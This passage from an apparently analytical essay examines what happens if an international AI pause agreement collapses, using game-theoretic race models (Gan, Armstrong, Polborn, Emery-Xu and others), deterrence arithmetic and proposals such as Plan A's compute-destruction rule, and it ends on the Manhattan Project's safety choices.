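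This reply is weaker if lessons from one model apply less well to much stronger ones. A method developed on one model might work on a slightly stronger successor but fail on one trained with sixteen times the compute. Researchers in the first race would then have an advantage, because they could adjust the method at each step. A developer restarting after a pause could remove that advantage by taking the time to train and study intermediate models.

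Research that doesn't transfer to stronger models has the same effect on the break-even calculation as research that nobody applies. If half of what researchers learn on capped models holds for stronger ones, the developer must apply about 57 percent of that half to break even. Diminishing returns also reduce the benefit of a pause. Gan assumes that knowledge grows at a constant rate as long as the safety share stays the same, whereas Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable. If the second year of a pause taught researchers half as much as the first, the developer would restart with 75 percent of the knowledge that constant growth would have produced, and the risk would be 42 percent instead of 28 percent.

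How far Belrose's objection applies depends on where the cap is set and whether it moves. Under Plan A, the cap would rise over time, so researchers would keep getting stronger models to study. Carlsmith also prefers restraint in stages, with a new safety standard for each level of capability and a practical way to meet it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would strictly cap new training, so it comes closest to the situation Belrose described.

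### Agreements that restrict safety research

Some supporters of a halt would not want researchers to use the time for ordinary alignment work. Carlsmith writes that they might think the current approach to AI is so hard to make safe that this research would fail, or fear that the research would produce breakthroughs in capability. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favor making humans more intelligent first and leaving alignment to those enhanced humans. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. If an agreement built around it collapsed in the third year, it might leave some useful biology but hardly any new AI safety methods.

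An agreement could also unintentionally obstruct safety research. Belrose considered alignment and capability research almost inseparable and predicted that safety projects would need official approval because they might make models more capable. The treaty draft bans research into more efficient training, and a study of how models learn could be either banned or allowed under that rule. By the earlier calculation, if such rules cut the pace of safety learning below roughly 30 percent of normal, a two-year pause would leave a developer worse off than no pause, even if the developer later applied every result.

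Carlsmith therefore wants an agreement to explicitly allow alignment research, including research done by AI systems. Those systems need computing power and must be capable enough to do useful work, so inspectors would have to allow some of what a stricter halt would forbid. He points out that governments may resist sharing results that reveal commercial or military secrets. He considers this manageable for safety research, because each developer could show that its own models were safe without publishing everything. But if methods spread more widely, an illegal project could use them sooner.

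This creates a tradeoff between the benefits of an agreement and the damage if it fails. Plan A would probably produce the most safety knowledge, because its researchers would have strong models, ample compute and each other's results. But the same assets could speed up a restart. A strict halt would probably produce less knowledge and a slower restart. The parties could reduce the tradeoff by publishing alignment techniques and test results while keeping the most powerful training methods secret, but only where they could separate the two.

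### Using the knowledge in a hurry

Carlsmith says that the state of technical research is fairly unlikely to get worse over time. That is plausible for results that researchers have written down and tested, but a manager under pressure to catch up with a rival may not use them.

Gan comes closest to testing this with a simulation in which the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and both takeoffs run to completion. Adopting half lowers the risk from 94 to 47 percent. In a race without a pause, the same rule lowers it only from 99 to 94 percent, because there is much less knowledge to adopt. Partial adoption can therefore be very valuable once enough research exists. But Gan assumes the one-half share, and adopting the results doesn't slow the follower in the simulation.

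Some knowledge takes much longer to use than other knowledge. A developer may be able to add a training method that makes models less likely to hide their aims to the next run with little delay. A better test that takes ten weeks would use up more than a third of a 6.5-month takeoff. A finding that a promising design is unsafe could take even longer to act on, because the developer would have to abandon the design and start again.

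Carlsmith warns against picturing restraint as a single pause that produces a lot of alignment progress before "the dam breaks" and the race resumes. He wants developers to keep meeting safety standards at every new level of capability. After a collapse, there might be nobody left to enforce those standards, so developers would be most likely to keep using safety knowledge that didn't slow them down. Researchers who expected an agreement to fail could prepare by turning slow tests into quick automatic ones and building safety methods into standard training software.

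## The case that deterrence and advance rules would limit the danger

The prospect of a dangerous second race might help to prevent one. If each government expects its rival to resume racing as soon as the rival discovers cheating, cheating gains it only a short head start, followed by a race that neither side wanted. People who take this view see the reconstitution race mainly as a threat that keeps the agreement in force. They add that governments can agree in advance on rules that would remove the worst features of the race if the threat fails.

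Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in a 1962 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that deterrence could still work after disarmament, because countries would still know how to build the weapons they had scrapped. A government thinking of rearming would have to expect its rivals to follow, which would deter it if its head start was too short to be decisive. In a 2009 essay in *Daedalus* on a world without nuclear weapons, Schelling warned that every former nuclear power would keep plans to rearm at short notice, and that in any crisis each would be tempted to move first.

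### When the threat of a restart works

Gan turns this reasoning into a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. Each can keep to the pause or secretly advance. Survival is worth 1 unit to a country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless only one of them advances. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Gan chose these values for illustration and does not claim evidence for them.

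| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0, although a joint pause would give each 2.5. If inspections reveal a violation in time, the other country can restart, and the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat is credible because the country that restarts also gets 1.0, more than the 0.6 from waiting.

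"In time" means before the violator catches up with its rival's paused program. For the follower, that window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. If inspectors uncover violations at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as the payoff from complying. Inspectors that weak would take 31 months on average to find a violation. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement in this game therefore depends on governments doing the calculation and being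 deterred by it. Even with adequate monitoring, both countries would race if each expected the other to.

### How much danger helps

The cost of monitoring limits how long the agreement can last. A country won't spend more on inspections than it gains from cooperating, which is C − R, where C is the payoff when both pause and R the payoff when both race. If T is the payoff from an unanswered breakout, the shortest response time that can support cooperation is

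w = 27 / (C − R) × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

where 27 is the cost of one unit of monitoring. With Gan's values this is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout.

A more dangerous race lowers R, which makes the consequences of discovery worse and both countries willing to pay for more inspections. The table varies only the risk of catastrophe when both countries race. Gan published only the 40 percent case. The other rows use the same equations, with end dates interpolated from Gan's published catch-up times.

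| Risk if both race | Payoff from racing | Payoff from waiting | Response time needed | Deterrence works until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 17.3 months | never |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.3 months | month 5.7 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.9 months | about month 28 |
| 53% | 0.61 | 0.6 | 4.5 months | about month 30 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | no length is enough | never |

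Greater danger therefore helps the agreement last only up to a point. Raising the risk from 40 to 50 percent extends the agreement by about nine months. Above about 53 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting, because joining the race would add more danger than the recovered share of control is worth. The rival knows this, so the threat of a race no longer deters it from cheating. A government weakens its own threat to race when it says publicly that a race would probably kill everyone.

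The 53 percent limit depends on how dangerous a lone violator is. Under Gan's values, a breakout by one country is half as risky as a race between two, so waiting offers some safety. If one reckless project were as dangerous as two, waiting would offer none, and by the same equations restarting would be the better choice up to a risk of 70 percent. A government that put the risk of advancing alone above 34 percent would not be tempted to break a working agreement, since its payoff of 2.5 from complying would exceed anything it could gain by breaking out. Convincing governments that their own project could destroy them may therefore deter them better than threatening them with a rival's project.

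Gan also runs the game with the takeoff model's risks, including an 80 percent risk from an immediate race. At first, neither monitoring nor threats can sustain the agreement. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but deterrence works only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for adequate monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying for it until month 5.3.

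The game probably overstates the benefit of cheating because it treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and finishes its takeoff first, in month 39.6. A breakout helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower can attack or coerce the leader before it recovers.

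### Promises and physical measures

Advance rules partly conflict with deterrence, because making the second race safer also makes it less frightening. If a rule cut the risk from that race from 40 to 30 percent and did nothing else, deterrence would fail after about 6 months instead of 19. A rule can avoid this if it also punishes the violator or gives the other side more time to respond.

Whether a rule works after a collapse depends on who still has to cooperate. A government can abandon a promise overnight, such as a commitment to keep testing for ten weeks. A rule with physical effects, such as one that leads a government to build its data centers in a distant country, is harder to undo because moving them home would take time.

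### Destroying the compute added since the deal

The most ambitious physical measure is Plan A's rule on new data centers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, says the United States would put its post-deal compute in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. The United States could not defend its data centers in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck them as it left so that China could not seize them. The same would apply to China in Canada. Each country would then fall back on a smaller reserve in "cold storage", roughly in line with the balance of power before the deal. The co-author says that placing the sites farther from the rival would make the two sides more likely to fight over the data centers or not bother to destroy them.

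According to Forethought, the chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. This may be a stronger safeguard than the threat to bomb a data center, because a president may hesitate to order a strike, while the chips would shut down if the rival stopped sending messages.

Gan's takeoff equation gives an idea of what the rule would achieve, although Gan doesn't apply it to this case. If K is the compute at the restart as a multiple of the compute at the start of the pause, the takeoff lasts T months, where

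√K × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

If the parties destroy everything they added, K is 1 and T is 18 months, as if there had been no pause. The next table assumes that compute had grown a hundredfold, as in Plan A's first three years, and that it doubles every six months again after the collapse.

| Share of added compute destroyed | Compute at restart | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100× | 2.9 months |
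| 50% | 50.5× | 4.0 months |
| 90% | 10.9× | 7.6 months |
| 99% | 2× | 14.4 months |
| All | 1× | 18 months |

Destroying nine tenths of the new compute would still leave a takeoff less than half as long as the original, so the rule has to eliminate nearly all of it. The rule also has to cover chip factories and robots as well as data centers. If the factories and robots survived and compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the takeoff would last about 13 months even if all the new compute were destroyed.

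The rule also can't undo progress in the models themselves. The 18-month figure applies if the parties are still at the start of the takeoff, but Plan A lets capability rise. If the best models were already halfway up Gan's scale when the deal collapsed, and both sides kept copies, the rest of the takeoff would last about 6 months with pre-deal compute.

Hidden chips would matter more after the destruction than before it. The co-author cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If the world's stock had grown a hundredfold since the deal, that share would equal half the compute that existed before the deal. China's declared reserve would be 8 percent of that pre-deal total and America's 80 percent, so the hidden chips could erase most of the American advantage.

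Forethought doubts that the injured country would actually destroy the cheater's data centers. In nuclear deterrence, each side spares the other because it fears retaliation, and the same logic would lead China to leave American data centers alone to save its own. If the United States had cheated, it might already have copied its new model and methods out of the data centers. If China destroyed them anyway, it would lose most of its own AI industry, and its disadvantage in compute would grow from 2:1 to 10:1. The United States would have more reason to carry out the threat, since mutual destruction would restore its old lead, so the threat is more believable against China than against America.

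In the units of Gan's game, reducing the risk of a race by 10 percentage points is worth 0.3 to each country, or 12 percent of the value of continued cooperation. A government that reasons this way will wreck its own data centers only if it expects to lose less than that, or if it believes the rule will reduce the risk by far more than 10 points. Forethought expects the losses to be enormous, because the factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

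False alarms are a serious concern because the evidence of a violation may be unclear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, contrasts the rule with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a panel of quarreling experts might have to decide whether a training run was dangerous. The critique adds that a country less dependent on AI chips could trigger the destruction just to cripple its rival, and that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In its reply, the AI Futures Project concedes that countries would have to handle disputes case by case but maintains that this would still be better than the present situation. Gan's game avoids the difficulty by assuming that inspectors' findings are always true and public.

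A simpler physical measure is not to build the extra compute. Forethought leans toward banning new data centers and chip factories at first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Nobody would have to destroy compute after a collapse, and governments could still add more later if they found a reliable way to control it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A favors a similar approach and thinks heavy limits on compute could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The main drawback is that developers would lack the compute for some safer but less efficient designs, such as large models whose reasoning people can read. The plan's co-author considers extra compute worth having for that reason, but admits that if the parties had not prepared to destroy it, a collapse could easily leave the world worse off than no slowdown.

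### Four months' notice

Finke bases the recommended four-month notice period on how quickly an outside country with enough chips to train at the permitted limit could build a data center for them. Finke assumes that such a training run needs roughly one large American data center. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes 12 months, but the fastest build of a frontier facility so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train again by the time the outside country could start training.

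The notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke designed it to keep members ahead of an outsider, and it offers less protection against a departing member. The United States and China would already have data centers full of chips, so they could begin a large training run on the day the notice expired. If building times fell, even Finke's original reasoning would justify a shorter period.

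Still, four months' warning is valuable. The other members could recall testers, prepare their security and decide on a restart schedule while inspections continued. The departing government might also change its mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed the decision before its notice ran out, although it withdrew ten years later.

A notice period has the unusual advantage of applying before the agreement ends, so nobody has to obey it afterward. It still depends on the departing country's consent. Finke assumes that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter if they want to keep trading with the others. A government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant within a year may not care about its reputation, and one that is already cheating has no reason to announce it.

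### Standards written before a restart

During the pause, governments could also decide what a developer must do before it resumes training. The United States took a comparable precaution after the 1963 test ban by keeping its laboratories ready to resume nuclear testing. For AI, the preparations would include safety tests as well as the means to restart.

Finke's proposal for an orderly ending contains most of what such a standard would need. Members would set up an organization at the start of the agreement and give it five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke intends the proposal for countries that relax the limits together, but each government could also write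 the conditions into its own law, where they would outlast the agreement.

Writing a good standard is hard. Finke describes a trial in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had made the first result its condition for restarting would have approved a system that outsiders could quickly defeat.

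A standard is harder to follow when a rival can move quickly. Suppose that after a two-year pause the standard requires developers to train models at two, four, eight and sixteen times the old compute, with ten weeks of tests at each stage. Testing alone would take 40 weeks, while a rival that ignored the standard could complete its takeoff in about 28. If the parties had destroyed the added compute, the rival would need about 78 weeks. The standard would then be easier to follow, because a careful developer would have a realistic chance of finishing its tests first.

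After a collapse, only each country's own government could enforce the standard, and that government would be under pressure to waive it. Companies would probably comply as long as regulators enforced it. Hardware could make part of the standard harder to waive. The Plan A co-author suggests that the cold-storage reserves could include models with costly safety features and large numbers of chips with a model's weights built into the hardware. Even a hurried manager could not use these chips to train a model or to run any but the safer ones. They would give a crash program safer assistants for its research but would not stop it from building a dangerous model on ordinary chips.

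### Safety channels between rivals

Requiring both countries to do the same safety research and share the results could also help the agreement last. In Gan's game, matched research makes cooperation worth more to both countries, and deterrence in a three-year pause would work until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The gain would remain even if monitoring costs rose by up to 27 percent, which leaves some room to pay for inspecting the research. But Gan assumes that the requirement ends as soon as either country breaks out.

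If the agreement collapsed, countries would still have the information they had already shared. The Plan A co-author estimates that the wider world would have 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions if companies published all their training methods, compared with 40 percent if selected auditors released only approved findings. Full publication would also let covert projects use 38 percent of all AI progress, compared with 24 percent under the auditor system. It would leave rivals better informed about safety after a collapse and less dependent on staying in contact, but it would make a secret breakout easier.

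Rivals would still need a channel for sharing new findings. They would have a selfish reason to keep one open, since a country that discovers a dangerous flaw in a common training method does not want its enemy to lose control of a model either. But each would also gain if a false warning persuaded the other to stop for a month, so neither could take a warning on trust. A developer could make its warnings more believable by sending the test that exposed the flaw, which the rival could run on its own models.

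## Whether close rivals cut safety: what the race models show

Warning channels and written standards help only if developers still want to use them when a rival is close behind. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built formal models of that choice. The models relate safety to conditions such as the number of rivals, their hostility and what they know about each other. None of the models covers a collapsed agreement, but a collapse could change those conditions. On this reasoning, developers would choose less safety in a second race than in the first only if the conditions had become worse.

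### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability, because their projects stop.

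Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, both know this, and enmity is 1, so each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The weaker team will therefore drop every precaution if that lets it win, which would give it a score of 0.9. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level to about 0.3, which makes the risk of disaster 70 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, its score would fall to 0.7, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The leader's extra caution would then raise the risk to about 80 percent.

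When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 and the risk would be 40 percent. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader would take every precaution.

### Rivals, hostility and the weight of skill

The next table shows the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the published formulas. The base case has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and each later row changes one of these values.

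| Case | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ of 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's nearest rival tends to be closer. Plan A would spread large data centers to more countries, so its collapse could move the world from the base case toward the third row. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters enough, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take chances.

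A collapse after a cheating scandal would probably increase enmity. In the model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 23 to 42 percent when capabilities are public. But the United States and China are already rivals. If, during the first race, each already regards the other's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, a scandal can't increase their enmity much.

μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can never gain more than 1 point by dropping its precautions, so when capabilities range from 0 to 4 the leader is often too far ahead for anyone to catch it that way. The narrower gap in compute under Plan A resembles a fall in μ, and halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent. Destroying the added compute would restore some of the old gap and so make the leader safer. The comparison is loose, since compute is only one part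 of capability.

### How inspections would affect a later race

Inspections can deter cheating while an agreement lasts, as they do in Gan's agreement game. Each government also learns from them how close its rival is, and will still know this after the inspectors leave.

If the two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 each knew only their own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 and the weaker team 0.45. The leader would win, with a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the teams learned that the gap was only 0.3, that risk would rise to 70 percent. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, learning the gap would instead lead the leader to move from a safety level of 0.9 to complete safety, and the risk would fall from 10 percent to zero.

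With these values, making capabilities public lowers the risk only if the weaker team has less than half of the leader's capability. An agreement that holds both sides to the same ceiling is unlikely to leave a gap that wide. The result can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little. With an enmity of 0.2 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 35 percent if capabilities are public and 72 percent if each team knows only its own. Inspection records would therefore be more dangerous after an angry breakout than after a fairly friendly withdrawal.

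A long, strict halt might come closer to the case where no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were roughly in this position, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. In the base case, a team that cut safety by 10 points would raise its chance of winning by about 5 points. It would also add 10 points of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it has no reason to cut. A government that restarted after ten years under the treaty draft might be similarly unsure, though it would soon learn more from its first large training runs.

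These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. State 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 71 percent of the time if m is 3, 86 percent if m is 6 and almost always if m is 20. When luck matters more, cutting safety gains less. For the teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, their equations give a risk of 61 percent at an m of 6 and 30 percent at an m of 3, compared with 70 percent without luck.

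The effect of knowing a rival's capabilities also depends on how much luck matters in the race. States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities but cut safety sharply when they discover a narrow one. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in more decisive races, where m is above 6.

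A reconstitution race could well be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. A state restarting with stored models, published methods and finished data centers would be in that position. If developers first had to find a new approach, luck would matter more and the inspection records would do less harm.

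Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it knew it was ahead. The case also concerns how many weapons were built, and offers little evidence about whether the builders skipped precautions. It is more useful as a warning that, after a breakout, a government could again overestimate a rival it can no longer inspect.

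Sharing research findings affects a race differently from revealing who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that hold their safety effort fixed and choose how fast to develop. In the model, a rule binding all three would lengthen their takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the danger added by its own research. Plan A's open publication partly does this. If publication stopped when the agreement collapsed, the rivals would know that they were close and could again pull ahead.

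Secrecy also makes restraint harder to restore. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, the firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when capabilities are hidden. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the teams choose their safety levels only once, so no team can hold back on condition that its rivals do too.

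### Whether extra competitors add danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race that is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer with more. Each competitor decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The least restricted technology therefore determines the risk. If there is no catastrophe, the competitors vie for a prize, and those with stronger technology are more likely to win it.

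A catastrophe costs each player 1, and π is the value of the prize to the player that wants it most. For a case in which the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions, Polborn calculates the probability of catastrophe with N players as

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

where α measures how strongly the contest favors the better system. If π is 0.1 and α is 30, a system that is 10 percent stronger than a single rival's wins 95 percent of the time. The probability of catastrophe is then 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten, although even the keenest player values the prize at only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost it. If α is 3, the figure for two players is 7 percent. These are the best outcomes that can last. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a single player gains nothing by keeping its own, so complete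 recklessness is always stable too.

The number of players matters because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to win the prize against nine rivals than against one, while dying is equally bad however many others die. In Armstrong's model, an extra team also tends to reduce the leader's margin. Polborn's model has no such margins, because every player ends up choosing the same restrictions. Nor does an extra player add a separate chance of failure, because all the systems share one unknown danger point. This assumption fits developers who share the same methods better than projects that could each fail in their own way.

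*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model that gives the opposite result to Polborn's earlier one. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Safety uses up money and chips in this model, whereas restrictions had no direct cost in the earlier one. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe is more likely when it does. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would destroy them anyway.

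The effect of extra compute also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also improve safety, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), because developers have enough for both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they increase the danger. Two national projects that restarted with ten times their old compute might therefore choose more safety than before, while many projects with the same increase would choose less. This partly answers the argument that accumulated compute makes a second race worse, though developers could still lack the time to use it.

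Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because both states test dangerous systems before either wins. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, their formula gives a safety level 55 percent as high as when only the winner's precautions matter. The exception is when luck or skill is so important that both states are fully safe in either case. Two national crash programs would probably run dangerous experiments at the same time, so Armstrong's assumption that only the winner's precautions matter may understate the danger of the race.

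The models also differ on how much one careful developer can achieve after a collapse. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan, rivals slow only partly, and a rule that binds everyone reduces the risk much more. In both cases the careful developer has to convince its rivals that it will slow down, which would be harder without inspectors.

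### When a state would choose to stay paused

The models discussed so far assume that everyone races and predict how carefully they do so. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would rather not race at all. Two of the paper's seven contributors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Each state either pauses, which makes its work slower but completely safe, or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms every state by C, which can be far larger than anything a state could gain by winning. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a disaster can't be worse than the victory of a bitter enemy.

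If the states are equally capable, a state whose rival has paused does better to pause as well when

C > (W / 0.3) × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] − 1

where σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it. If the rival is racing, a state does better to pause only when

C > (0.85W / 0.3) × [exp(0.15/σ) − 1] − 1

The table gives the values of C above which a state pauses, calculated from these conditions.

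| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Rival has paused | Rival is racing |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Suppose both governments think that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. With the values in the first row, each would keep an agreement as long as the other did. If one left, the other would restart, since 3 is well below 8.9. Neither government would have changed its view of the danger, but each would now face a rival that was racing. The model can therefore explain why an agreement serves both sides and why it gives way to a race so easily.

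With greater uncertainty, the second threshold falls to 2.2 and the same two governments would each stay paused even if the other raced. A government might be this unsure after a long halt, but not if it knew exactly how to turn its chips and stored models into superintelligence.

An unequal start can lead to a one-sided race. Consider a case where W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains in speed by racing. The leader stays paused whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, but the weaker state races whatever the leader does until C is above about 3.6. Between those values, only the weaker state races.

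In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. Every player suffers the same catastrophe, so its size cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy its AI. The results differ because a state can reduce the danger by waiting in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the winner's precautions determine the risk and a state that pauses might still win. A government would have no safety reason to wait if it expected its rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway.

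In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing carries a 15 percent risk in both the first race and the second, so the model can't show whether the second would be less careful. It covers the decision to restart racing, while the other models cover how much safety a state would choose after restarting.

### Politics, organizations and mistaken estimates

All of these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker that pursues its own interest. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face elections every four years, and that short-term politics can conflict with a country's long-term interest. Voters can punish a president for falling behind China well before anyone knows whether extra safety tests were worthwhile. Politicians may also race against a rival that isn't racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,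 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, although a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first. Such calls would be harder to resist after a broken agreement.

Crash programs also involve many people with different aims. A manager whose career depends on meeting a deadline may cancel a test the government would have wanted, and the government may never find out. Engineers can also refuse to continue, or warn officials who can stop the work. The models leave out both possibilities, so they could overstate or understate how much safety a program would cut. The record of how companies have behaved under pressure is better evidence on this point.

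The models also assume that developers know how dangerous their own choices are. In the first row of the table above, a state that correctly believes racing carries a 15 percent risk will keep to a mutual pause if C is above 1.6. If it wrongly believes the risk is 5 percent and expects the same gain in speed, the threshold rises to 6.8, so its government could regard loss of control as six times as bad as victory is good and still break the agreement. Competition makes such errors more dangerous, because the developers who most underestimate the risk tend to take the fewest precautions, which makes them more likely to finish first.

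## What the Manhattan Project skipped and what it kept

The race models leave out deadlines, secrecy and disagreements within an organization. All three shaped the Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the first atomic bombs. It formally began in August 1942, General Leslie Groves took charge a month later, and at its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people. *Manhattan* (Jones, 1985), the US Army's official history, describes a belief in early 1943 that the country was in a desperate race with Germany. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, but the Americans didn't know this. They made many of their safety choices believing that a rival might finish first.

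### Testing the theory and the weapon

The project's most famous safety question, whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere, came up in 1942, before the project formally existed. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts that a small group of physicists, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, met at Berkeley that July. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), Teller suggested that year that the bomb's heat might make hydrogen in air and water fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's plutonium research, worried about this until several physicists gave persuasive reasons why it couldn't happen.

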